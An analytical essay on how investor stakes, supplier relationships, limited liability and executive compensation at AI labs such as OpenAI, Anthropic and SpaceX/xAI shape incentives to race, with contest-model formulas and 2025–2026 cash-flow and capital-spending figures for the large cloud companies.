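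Amazon gains about eight times as much from a dollar of Anthropic's profit as from a dollar of OpenAI's, so as a shareholder it would make more if OpenAI lost. Google has an even stronger reason to want Anthropic to lose, because it owns all of a competing lab. Withholding votes from such shareholders protects Anthropic from sabotage by a rival, but it also denies a say to some of the owners who would gain most from a less intense race.

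The stakes also affect how a race shows up in the investors' reported profits. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private holdings added $62.9 billion to its reported gains, and Lichtenberg found that most of this came from Anthropic's rising value. Microsoft, by contrast, has to record its share of OpenAI's losses, and the investment cut its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An Amazon executive who wants good quarterly figures may therefore welcome a lab's expansion more than a Microsoft executive would, though both companies' stakes could be gaining value.

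### Shareholders who sell the computing power

A supplier does not just bear part of a lab's costs, because some of that money comes back as revenue. Let *a* be the supplier's share of lab 1, and *m* its profit on each dollar that lab 1 spends. If both labs follow the wishes of a supplier in this position, each spends

*x* = (1 − *s*)*V*/(4(1 − *m*/*a*)).

The profit *m* has the same effect here as the pleasure *e* that managers took in a large budget. For the investor with 10 per cent of one lab and 2 per cent of the other, a profit of 2 cents on the dollar raises preferred spending from 20 back to 25. At 5 cents it rises to 40, which leaves each lab a profit of only 10. At 10 cents or more, every extra dollar of spending makes the supplier richer even if it does nothing for the lab.

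In general, if a supplier's profit on each dollar of lab spending is greater than its share of the rival, the supplier wants more spending than an ordinary owner would.

Nvidia seems to be far past that point. It owns less than 5 per cent of Anthropic, so it bears less than 5 cents of each dollar the lab spends. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the quarter to July 2026, keeping about 75 cents of each dollar of sales before research, overheads and tax. When chips are scarce, this comparison overstates Nvidia's interest in any single lab, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to another buyer.

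Amazon bears about 15 cents of each dollar that Anthropic spends, so it gains from wasteful spending only if it makes more than that in profit on the dollar. But Amazon also earns money when Anthropic sells. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales.

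Suppliers also gain when more labs race. In the model, two labs spend a total of 50 and three spend a total of 67, while the labs' combined profit falls from 50 to 33. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, made a similar point about the market in August 2026, when he said that one lab had driven the buildout a year earlier but several were now "scaling in parallel". Amazon also sells to competing labs. OpenAI has committed to using about two gigawatts of Amazon's chip capacity, and Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to five.

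None of this proves that a supplier has pushed a lab to spend more. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its investment in Anthropic is separate from their commercial relationship. Long contracts also give suppliers less reason to push. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. But Anthropic can't save that money by slowing down, so the contracts also remove one of its own reasons for restraint.

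### Evidence from airlines and cereal

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing firms. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied US airlines, many of which had the same large fund managers among their main shareholders. They compared changes in ticket prices on each route with changes in the overlap between the owners of the airlines flying it, and estimated that common ownership raised prices by 3 to 7 per cent. Part of their evidence came from BlackRock's takeover of another fund manager in 2009, which changed the overlap for reasons that had little to do with air fares.

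*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, 2023) proposes a way that common ownership could weaken competition without investors intervening in individual prices, which they seem unlikely to do. Investors with stakes in several rivals gain less when one firm beats the others, so they have less reason to insist on pay that rises steeply with performance. The manager then makes less effort to cut costs, and the firm competes less fiercely. The paper's data fit this account, since executives' rewards depended less on performance in firms with more common ownership.

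Other economists dispute the airline result. The standard measure of common ownership combines who owns each airline with the airlines' market shares on the route. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) found that the link with prices came from the market shares, not the ownership. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) found that cereal prices were more consistent with firms maximising their own profits than with firms looking after their shareholders' other holdings.

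For AI labs there is a more basic difficulty, which is that a shareholder's wishes matter only if the shareholder has influence. The theory behind this research therefore weights owners by their control. If owner *i* has a share *a*ᵢ of lab 1, a share *b*ᵢ of lab 2 and influence *c*ᵢ over lab 1, then lab 1 behaves as if

*s* = Σ*c*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ.

A founder might own 10 per cent of lab 1 and none of lab 2, while a fund owns 10 per cent of lab 1 and 4 per cent of lab 2. If they have equal influence over lab 1, *s* is 4/20, or 0.2, and the lab would spend 20 when its rival is in the same position. If the fund has no influence, *s* is zero and spending returns to 25. Amazon and Google are closer to the second case, because their Anthropic shares carry no vote on general matters. The mechanism described by Antón and colleagues would require them to use votes to choose a relaxed chief executive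 or a flatter pay scheme, which they can't do.

Common owners may still have a weaker way to reduce competition. In *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, Hemphill and Kahan (2020) doubted most of the proposed mechanisms but took seriously one they called selective omission. An investor presses for changes that help its whole portfolio and stays quiet about those that would help one firm at another's expense. This requires no votes and would be hard for outsiders to detect.

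The airline research also concerns investors who don't sell aeroplanes to the airlines. A shareholder that supplies a lab profits from the lab's spending, so it might welcome an increase that an index fund would oppose. Weaker competition among airlines harms the public by raising fares. Among labs, it could raise prices or delay products, but it could still benefit the public overall by reducing the risk of disaster.

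### How investors can put pressure on a lab

Even without voting rights, investors could still influence labs. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 research proposal, questions the common view that investors force reluctant executives to race. Companies that seek profit tend to survive and attract capital, but only on average and over long periods. Investors often fail to stop a particular company from making a terrible decision in the short term.

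Contracts give some owners power over particular decisions. Amazon signed its $35 billion commitment to OpenAI in February (Amazon, 2026). It can buy the shares at any time, but must buy them once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists in the United States. According to Calcbench, the Financial Times reported that the milestone is artificial general intelligence. If so, OpenAI could receive up to $35 billion for reaching it. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as deliveries and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. It paid half when Anthropic listed, and the rest still depends on the milestones. Both deals offer the labs money for making progress. However, Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

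Refusing to fund the next round is a stronger threat, but how strong depends on when the lab needs cash. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale. That more than covers the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, so the company could ignore almost any single investor for a while. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, and unless revenue grows enough to pay for them, it will have to raise money from investors again. Investors could then ask for restraint, or equally for faster growth.

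Investors put less direct pressure on a lab by selling their shares to other investors, because the lab keeps the money it has already raised. But a lower share price makes the next share issue more costly and staff shares less attractive. So far, investors seem to have been more eager than wary. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, although Axios had suggested that its status as a public benefit corporation might put some buyers off.

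Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly tried to use informal pressure in April 2026. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that they questioned whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, should lead the company through its planned stock market listing, and suggested Bret Taylor, the board's chair, as a possible replacement. Taylor publicly backed Altman.

The shareholders' main reported concern was a textbook agency conflict. Altman had reportedly asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a fusion company in which he is a major shareholder, and had pushed for funding for the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family office has a stake. The reported complaints were not about OpenAI moving too fast or neglecting safety. These shareholders could not have dismissed Altman themselves, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Their influence came mainly from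 the trouble that unhappy investors can cause before a listing. Microsoft similarly had influence without board votes in November 2023 because of its importance to OpenAI.

### Losses that owners do not bear

Even an investor with complete control of a lab might take risks that are bad for society. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose everything they put into a company, but courts can't normally make them pay its remaining debts or damages. This lets people buy shares without risking their homes, but Askell and colleagues noted that it is also one reason companies may give too little weight to the worst accidents.

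A hypothetical lab has shares worth $100 billion. A careful release would leave their value unchanged. A fast release has a 90 per cent chance of raising it to $120 billion and a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that makes the shares worthless and does $500 billion of damage to others. The shareholders prefer the fast release because its expected value to them is $108 billion. If they also had to pay for the damage, that value would fall to $58 billion. Under limited liability, they would make the same choice even if the damage were $1,000 billion.

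Owners are most tempted to gamble when their shares are worth little, because they have little left to lose. Jensen and Meckling described this problem in firms with heavy debt. It suggests that the owners of a struggling lab may be more willing to gamble than those of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price. Anthropic's owners could in principle bear the cost of a very large accident, if courts held the company responsible, but not the cost of a global catastrophe.

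Owners also differ in how much of the damage they bear through their other investments. Suppose that $400 billion of the $500 billion falls on other listed companies, and that an index fund owns 5 per cent of those companies and of the lab. In expectation, the fast release earns the fund $0.4 billion on its lab shares but costs it $2 billion on its other shares, so the fund would prefer the careful release. A venture fund that owns only AI companies might prefer the fast one. The index fund's managers, however, earn small fees on everything they hold, so they have little reason to spend much effort steering one lab. Neither fund's accounts would include harm to people outside the stock market.

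Suppliers can lose more than their shares in a lab if they also lend to it or guarantee its payments. Nvidia has committed credit support of up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. This commitment gives Nvidia a strong reason to care whether the tenant can pay, but a reason to care about an accident only if it would stop the payments.

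## What do executives personally gain from being first?

Executives who hold shares in a lab gain from a fast release just as other shareholders do, and limited liability protects them in the same way. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also gain control, prestige, and profitable deals for their other companies.

### Which gains reward winning

In the contest model, managers received a share *a* of the owners' gains and losses, a private benefit *B* from winning, and a private benefit *e* from each unit spent. They also suffered a personal loss *R* if there was a disaster.

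Ordinary shares in the lab are part of *a*. Their value rises with anything that makes the lab more valuable, including a profitable second place, and falls when the lab wastes money. An executive whose only stake in the race was these shares would want the same things as the owners.

Control means running the lab and deciding what it does. An executive keeps it as long as the lab survives and nobody removes them, so control is mainly a reward for survival. The model has no separate term for survival, but a disaster that closed the lab would end the executive's control, so the value of control belongs in *R* and encourages caution. If losing labs close or are sold to rivals, only the winner keeps control, and its value belongs in *B* instead. The same is true for an executive who cares more about being in charge of the first very powerful AI than about running a company.

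Prestige goes mostly to whoever is first, so it is the clearest case of *B*. Some prestige comes from commanding a huge budget, which is part of *e*.

A side deal sends the lab's money or business to another company in which the executive has a stake. The executive's gain usually grows with the lab's size. Suppose an executive owns 10 per cent of a power company that receives 5 cents of every dollar the lab spends and keeps a fifth of that as profit. The executive gains a tenth of a cent per dollar, so *e* is 0.001. If the executive also owns 2 per cent of the lab, and so bears 2 cents of each dollar it spends, this gain is like a 5 per cent discount on everything the lab buys. The discount doesn't depend on where the lab finishes in the race.

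### Shares, options and milestones

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. A milestone award gives the executive shares only if the company reaches a target. Both pay in the company's stock, but they can reward very different decisions than ordinary shares do.

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion. A careful plan would certainly raise its value to $110 billion. A bold plan has an equal chance of raising it to $160 billion or cutting it to $40 billion, for an average of $100 billion. The table shows what an executive would get on average.

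| Reward | Careful plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of the shares | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Options on 1 per cent, exercise price at today's value | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Options on 1 per cent, exercise price at a tenth of today's value | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1 per cent of the shares, but only if the lab reaches $150 billion | Nothing | $0.8 billion |

The owners prefer the careful plan, and so does an executive who holds shares. Options with an exercise price set at today's value make the bold plan three times as attractive to the executive as the careful one, because the executive gains if the value rises and loses nothing extra if it falls. The milestone award pays nothing for the careful plan.

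Options with an exercise price far below the share price gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk held options on 352.5 million SpaceX shares at about $8.40 each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the company expected to list at $135. If the share price fell by $10, he would lose $10 on each option, as he would on a share. Holding many such options is therefore weak evidence that an executive wants to gamble.

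New options would speed up the contest. Suppose that both managers hold only options, with an exercise price equal to their lab's value before the race, and that there is no risk of disaster. If a lab loses, its options are worthless however little it spent. Its manager therefore counts the cost of spending only in the case where the lab wins, and lab 1's manager maximises

(*V* − *x*₁)*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

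When both managers do this, each spends *x* = *V*/3. With a prize of $100 billion, that is $33.3 billion instead of the owners' $25 billion, however many options the managers hold. A milestone award that pays only if the lab wins adds to *B*.

### Brockman's stake in OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, disclosed in court on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that he had invested none of his own money. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5 per cent. By November the valuation had reached $1.25 trillion, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*, and the same percentage would have been worth $44 billion.

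Brockman was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started xAI. Musk accused Brockman and Sam Altman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyer asked Brockman about a line he wrote in his private journal in 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The lawyer also asked why Brockman had not given most of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

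OpenAI president Greg Brockman, questioned about his $30 billion stake in the company, testified that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake*, 2026). He said that when he received the stake in 2018, nothing suggested OpenAI would ever succeed financially. He also denied that his wealth conflicted with a duty to humanity, arguing that the company had built the best-funded nonprofit in history.

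Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Musk's side treated Brockman's $30 billion stake as proof of a conflict. The stake may conflict with OpenAI's mission, since Brockman loses money when the company gives up profit for safety. But it brings his interests closer to those of the owners. Someone with 3.5 per cent of a lab loses $35 million when it wastes $1 billion, so Brockman has a good reason not to race further than other shareholders would like. He would still value a dollar's worth of prestige as much as about $28 of the owners' money.

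### Altman's missing shares

In an interview published in October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that he held no direct equity in the company and had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called the decision not to take equity a mistake that had damaged trust in him.

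Altman's position had not changed by November, when he appeared with Brockman at a *New York Times* conference. Brockman said he had urged Altman to take equity when they set up the company, and Altman answered, "I should have listened to Greg." NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* put Altman's salary at about $76,000.

If *a* is zero, the owners' prize and the owners' costs both drop out of the contest formula, leaving

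*x* = *B*/(4(*dR* − *e*)).

Without shares, the worried managers from the earlier example would spend 15.6, down from 22.3 when they owned 2 per cent of the lab. Eager managers would keep spending until someone stopped them, because each unit brings them a little status and costs them nothing. A chief executive without shares could therefore move much more slowly or much faster than the owners want, depending on his other motives.

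Altman told an interviewer that he no longer wanted more possessions. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to do interesting work with a large impact and to leave a mark. These motives belong mainly to *B*, although a person can also leave a mark by running a lab that avoids a catastrophe.

In the same interview, he said that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and that if its shares fell after a listing because it missed profit targets, "then it falls". Investors could read this as loyalty to the mission, but it would also be easy to say for someone who would lose almost nothing if the shares fell.

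### Helion and other outside interests

Most of Altman's money is outside OpenAI. Forbes estimated his wealth at $3.1 billion, according to HotNews.ro. He built up stakes in hundreds of start-ups while he ran Y Combinator. Some of these companies later signed lucrative deals with OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint carried in April 2026. He has also borrowed against his start-up shares to make further investments.

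One of Sam Altman's biggest holdings is the fusion company Helion, in which he invested $375 million in 2021. Investors valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025. After it fell behind on its technical promises and began to run short of cash, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Before dilution from the new shares, a 1 per cent stake in Helion would have risen in value from $54 million to about $350 million.

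OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, but it signed a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion cited the contract when it approached other investors. Helion's revised plan was to raise $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, which would make each 1 per cent of the company worth $150 million.

Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decisions about Helion, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He left Helion's board in March 2026, saying it was hard to serve on both boards while the companies explored working together. After reinstating him in 2023, OpenAI's directors set up an audit committee to review such conflicts and adopted a stronger policy, but they never published its details. The board's chair called Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

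The refusal is decent evidence that monitoring at OpenAI can stop a bad deal, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict affects everyone else. Mint reported that some employees avoided an internal channel for discussing the investment because they feared a court might one day read their comments. Even when an executive is recused from the vote, the people who assess the proposal still work for him.

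A stake in Helion belongs to *e* as a motive for racing. The company's shares should gain value if AI labs need enormous amounts of power, and it doesn't much matter which lab buys it. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to buy Helion's electricity from 2028. An investor in Helion therefore has a reason to want a large AI industry but little reason to want OpenAI to come first.

Altman's rivalry with Musk could be a stronger motive for him to win than money. In 2025 he proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of the rocket maker Stoke Space to help build data centres in orbit, which would have put him in direct competition with Musk's SpaceX. OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a competitor of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. Altman helped start Merge Labs and sits on its board, but his spokesperson said he owned none of it. If the investment served a private interest of his, that interest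 probably wasn't financial.

### Musk's awards at SpaceX

SpaceX pays Musk a salary of $54,080. In 2026 it also gave him two awards of restricted shares, which become fully his only if the company meets certain conditions while he still works there.

One award consists of 302,072,285 shares in 12 equal parts. Each part has a market-value milestone, starting at $1.065 trillion and rising in steps of $500 billion to $6.565 trillion. None of the shares vest until SpaceX also completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year".

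One milestone covers about 25.2 million shares, worth $3.4 billion at the expected listing price of $135. Later milestones would pay more because the shares would be worth more by then. SpaceX originally set each milestone's shares at 0.20 per cent of the company, counting all the shares it had promised to issue. At that percentage, the first milestone would pay about $2.1 billion and the last about $13.1 billion if the number of shares stayed the same.

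These jumps could create a conflict near each milestone. Suppose the orbital data centres are finished and SpaceX is worth just under the $2.065 trillion milestone. If its value rises by $1 billion and passes that milestone, the shareholders together gain $1 billion, but Musk receives shares worth about $4.1 billion. He might then accept a gamble that the other shareholders would refuse.

The computing target rewards size, so it works like a version of *e* that Musk receives all at once. Musk had a similar award at xAI that depended only on valuation, and SpaceX took over that award when it bought the lab. He had earned the first part of it by March 2026, when SpaceX cancelled those shares and replaced them with the new award, which made building computing capacity a condition of the whole payment. The new award still requires investors to value the company highly, which gives Musk some reason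 not to build capacity that nobody wants. The target of 100 terawatts is 2,000 times the 50 gigawatts in OpenAI's contract with Helion, so it may have little influence on what he does next year.

The second award is a billion shares in 15 parts. One part would be worth $9 billion at the listing price, but SpaceX must also establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Musk may never receive this money, but he can already vote the shares in both awards, which gives him more control.

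A smaller award to Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, may be more relevant to everyday spending. He held 4 million options that would vest if free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) rose above a set level. In January 2026 the board changed the test to adjusted EBITDA, a profit measure that leaves out the declining value of buildings and equipment. He now earns 371,125 options, worth about $43 million at the listing price, for each $10 billion of adjusted EBITDA.

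Buying a data centre immediately reduces free cash flow. The purchase price never reduces adjusted EBITDA, which also excludes the loss if SpaceX later writes the building off. The change therefore removed a small personal penalty for expansion a month before SpaceX took on xAI. Johnsen's options would still lose value if investors decided the company was wasting its money.

Musk has also controlled both sides of large deals. xAI bought his social media company X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Someone in this position can profit from a wrong price if he owns more of one company than of the other. For instance, if he owned 40 per cent of the buyer and 60 per cent of the seller, and the buyer overpaid by $10 billion, he would lose $4 billion as a buyer and gain $6 billion as a seller. Nothing in SpaceX's description of the two mergers shows that either price was wrong.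 But a deal like this can reward an executive even if his lab is losing the race, because money from the other company's shareholders can keep the lab running.

### Anthropic's founders and their pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have much simpler stakes. Each held between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of the ordinary shares before the November 2026 listing, according to a table that Financial Express compiled from the prospectus. Each arranged to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing. The holding of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, fell from 240.6 million shares to 237.3 million, and the sale and dilution from the new shares reduced his stake to 3.2 per cent.

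Each founder received about $280 million from the sales at the final price of $83 a share. At $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic first proposed, the same shares would have brought in almost exactly $250 million, so the founders probably aimed for that round sum. They sold only about 1.4 per cent of their holdings, so a great deal of their money still depends on Anthropic's future.

The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity comes to $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have given away everything they intended to. Even if all seven founders fulfil the pledge, each will still have about $4 billion.

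How much the pledge weakens the money motive depends on how a founder feels about the causes that will receive the money. Let *g* be the value that he or she puts on a donated dollar compared with a dollar to keep. A founder with 3.2 per cent of the company then acts as if

*a* = 0.032(0.2 + 0.8*g*).

Someone who values a donated dollar as much as a kept one (*g* = 1) still acts like the owner of 3.2 per cent, while someone who gets nothing from the donations (*g* = 0) acts like the owner of 0.64 per cent.

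A weaker money motive can make the race faster or slower, depending on what else the founder wants. If each founder faced a rival run by someone similar, then with the eager managers' tastes the first would spend 30.8 in the contest and the second 64.8, which is more than the lab could expect to win. With the worried managers' tastes, they would spend 23.1 and 19.8. As with Altman's lack of shares, giving up money gives more weight to the person's other motives. A founder who makes such a pledge may also care more than most about harm to other people, which the formula leaves out.

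The pledge doesn't reduce the prestige a founder gains from winning and might even increase it, since the founder of a winning lab can make a larger and more famous gift. Founders also keep control, because each has one vote in the company that holds Anthropic's special founders' share, however many ordinary shares he or she has given away. Amodei also has permanent authority to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity. Arrangements like this let a founder give away shares and still vote them.

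### Inferring motives from money

Financial records can rule out some explanations for why executives race. Altman can't be racing mainly to make his OpenAI shares more valuable, because he has hardly any. Brockman does stand to gain financially, so an explanation of his behaviour can't assume otherwise. But holdings would not reveal whether a founder orders chips to make money, to become famous or because they believe the world is safer with a responsible lab in front.

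Statements are weaker evidence when the people making them benefit from being believed. This applies to Brockman's testimony, Altman's interviews and Anthropic's claim in its listing documents, reported by The Straits Times, that it has a "low-ego" culture. Brockman's journal is more convincing because he wrote it for himself, but it shows only that he wanted to be rich, not what he would have given up for it.

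A choice is usually better evidence of motive when it means giving up money. Altman turned down equity that might have made him as rich as Brockman, but Brockman testified that in 2018 nobody could see a fortune coming. If so, Altman's refusal and Brockman's acceptance of a stake are both weak evidence of whether greed motivated them.

Predicting whether an executive will race too hard requires knowing how much money prestige is worth to that person. If the owners' prize is $1 trillion, someone with Brockman's 3.5 per cent stake would gain $35 billion from winning. Prestige would have to be worth $3.5 billion to that person to increase the gain by a tenth. That figure seems implausibly high, though perhaps less so for someone who already has $30 billion.

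## Is AI capital spending a case of empire-building?

Empire-building means expanding a firm beyond the size that serves its owners because managers gain from size. An executive who enjoys a large budget can push a lab to race harder only if somebody supplies the money. Alphabet and Meta can fund data centres from advertising revenue, and Microsoft from software revenue, without asking shareholders to approve each one. That gives their executives room for empire-building. Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) sets out the best-known theory of when managers do this.

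### Jensen's free cash flow theory

Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a firm takes in $10 billion a year and such projects cost $6 billion. The other $4 billion is free cash flow. The owners would do best if the firm paid it out to them to invest elsewhere, but the managers may prefer to keep it, because a bigger firm brings them more power and usually more pay. If they spend it on projects worth only $3 billion, the owners lose $1 billion.

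A promise to pay higher dividends would help a little, but managers can break it the following year. Jensen thought debt worked better, because lenders can take a firm to court if it stops paying. When a firm borrows money and hands it to shareholders, its managers commit its future cash in a way they can't easily undo, a kind of commitment that Jensen and Meckling had earlier called "bonding".

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose about tenfold in the 1970s, which gave oil companies a lot of cash when he thought the industry needed to shrink. Managers kept exploring for oil, and also bought retailers, mines and makers of office equipment. Jensen cited research by McConnell and Muscarella, who found that share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more spending on exploration, but tended to rise when other industrial companies announced more investment.

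Jensen worried less about fast-growing firms with good projects and no spare cash, because they have to keep raising money from investors, who can examine their plans each time. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that companies will waste money while they have plenty of cash and show restraint once they need outside funding.

Company accounts define free cash flow differently, as operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before it invests) minus capital expenditure, or capex. If the firm above spent $11 billion, its accounts would show free cash flow of minus $1 billion. By Jensen's definition it had $4 billion, and its managers spent all of that, plus $1 billion of borrowed money, on projects that owners would have refused. Managers can therefore be empire-building even when the accounts show negative free cash flow, and empire-building may even be the reason it is negative.

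### Tests on lawsuits, oil companies and company accounts

A firm with plenty of cash often has good projects too. If a cloud company's customers start paying it more, it has both more money and a better reason to build data centres. Investment that rises with cash is therefore weak evidence of waste. Two of the best-known tests use cases where firms gained or lost cash for reasons unrelated to their investment opportunities.

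*What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) followed 11 companies that received large sums from lawsuits they had won or settled. The money did not improve their prospects, which were mostly poor, so managers acting in shareholders' interests would have paid much of it out. Most of the companies kept it, and several bought businesses, often in unrelated industries, that did badly. The sample is tiny, but the cash was close to a pure windfall.

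*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) studied how oil companies' divisions in other industries responded when the oil price roughly halved in 1986. These divisions, about 40 in all, cut their investment compared with other firms in the same industries. The cuts fell mainly on divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. Companies therefore seem to use money from rich divisions to pay for investment in poorer ones. However, the study doesn't show whether the companies cancelled wasteful projects or good ones.

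*Over-investment of Free Cash Flow* (Richardson, 2006) covered far more companies, with about 58,000 yearly observations from 1988 to 2002. Richardson predicted each company's new investment from its growth prospects, size, age, debt, cash, share returns, industry and past investment, and treated any spending above the prediction as over-investment. Over-investment was concentrated in the companies with the most free cash flow, which on average over-invested about a fifth of that cash. Companies with activist shareholders seemed to over-invest less.

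Richardson's method depends on predicting investment correctly. It would probably find huge over-investment in AI, because a formula based largely on past behaviour would not have predicted that Alphabet would double its capital spending in a year. The result would be the same whether or not the data centres later proved profitable.

### Cash flow and capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Five large companies pay for much of the computing power that labs use. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have their own labs, while Amazon and Oracle mainly build for others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The table compares the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. Amazon's figures cover the twelve months to September, and Oracle's cover June to August.

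| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 48.4 to 42.3 | 24.0 to 51.4 | 24.5 to −9.1 |
| Amazon | 130.7 to 168.3 | 115.9 to 210.7 | 14.8 to −42.4 |
| Meta | 30.0 to 32.8 | 19.4 to 34.9 | 10.6 to −2.1 |
| Microsoft | — | 34.9 to 45.2 | 25.7 to 18.6 |
| Oracle | 8.1 to 23.1 | 8.5 to 28.5 | −0.4 to −5.4 |

The 2026 figures come from published company results (Amazon, 2026; Meta, 2026; Oracle, 2026), Gerut's (2026) *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* and CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes leased equipment, which reduces free cash flow only as the company makes the lease payments.

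Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months to reach that range. Meta's full-year plan is $135 billion to $145 billion, and Microsoft's is $175 billion.

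Epoch AI, a research organisation, fitted growth rates to the combined accounts of these five companies from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23 per cent a year and capital expenditure by about 70 per cent. At those rates, the share of cash flow that goes into capital expenditure doubles in a little over two years. Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, although the date shifts by a quarter or so depending on the starting point and how seasonal swings are treated.

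At two of the companies, capital expenditure overtook operating cash flow sooner than those trends implied. Epoch AI projected that this would happen around the first quarter of 2027 at Alphabet and around the third at Meta. By September 2026, Alphabet had already had two quarters of negative free cash flow, and Meta had had one.

All five companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. If a company pays $10 billion for chips it expects to use for five years, its cash falls by $10 billion immediately, but its profit falls by only $2 billion in the first year. Alphabet could therefore report a $26.2 billion profit in a quarter when it had a cash shortfall.

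### Borrowing without much restraint

One would expect determined empire-builders to spend all of their company's cash, but Jensen's theory does not easily explain why spending kept rising after the cash ran out. In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). It also told investors that capital expenditure would rise strongly in 2027, according to Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026).

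The differences between the companies are also the opposite of what we would expect if spare cash drove the spending. Microsoft had the most free cash flow of the five in the third quarter of 2025, so its executives should have been the most tempted to expand, but its capital expenditure then grew by 30 per cent, the least of the five. Oracle had no free cash flow, and its capital expenditure more than tripled. Five companies are too few to settle the question, especially as Oracle had signed contracts that obliged it to build, but the comparison doesn't support the spare-cash explanation.

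Lenders to a company as rich as Alphabet don't need to agree with its managers' plans, which weakens the reply that lenders have looked at those plans and approve. Suppose Alphabet borrows $10 billion for a data centre that will only ever bring in $6 billion. Advertising profits repay the lenders in full, and the shareholders lose $4 billion. A company that owned nothing except the data centre could not have borrowed that much for it, so Alphabet's cheap loans mostly reflect lenders' confidence in its search engine.

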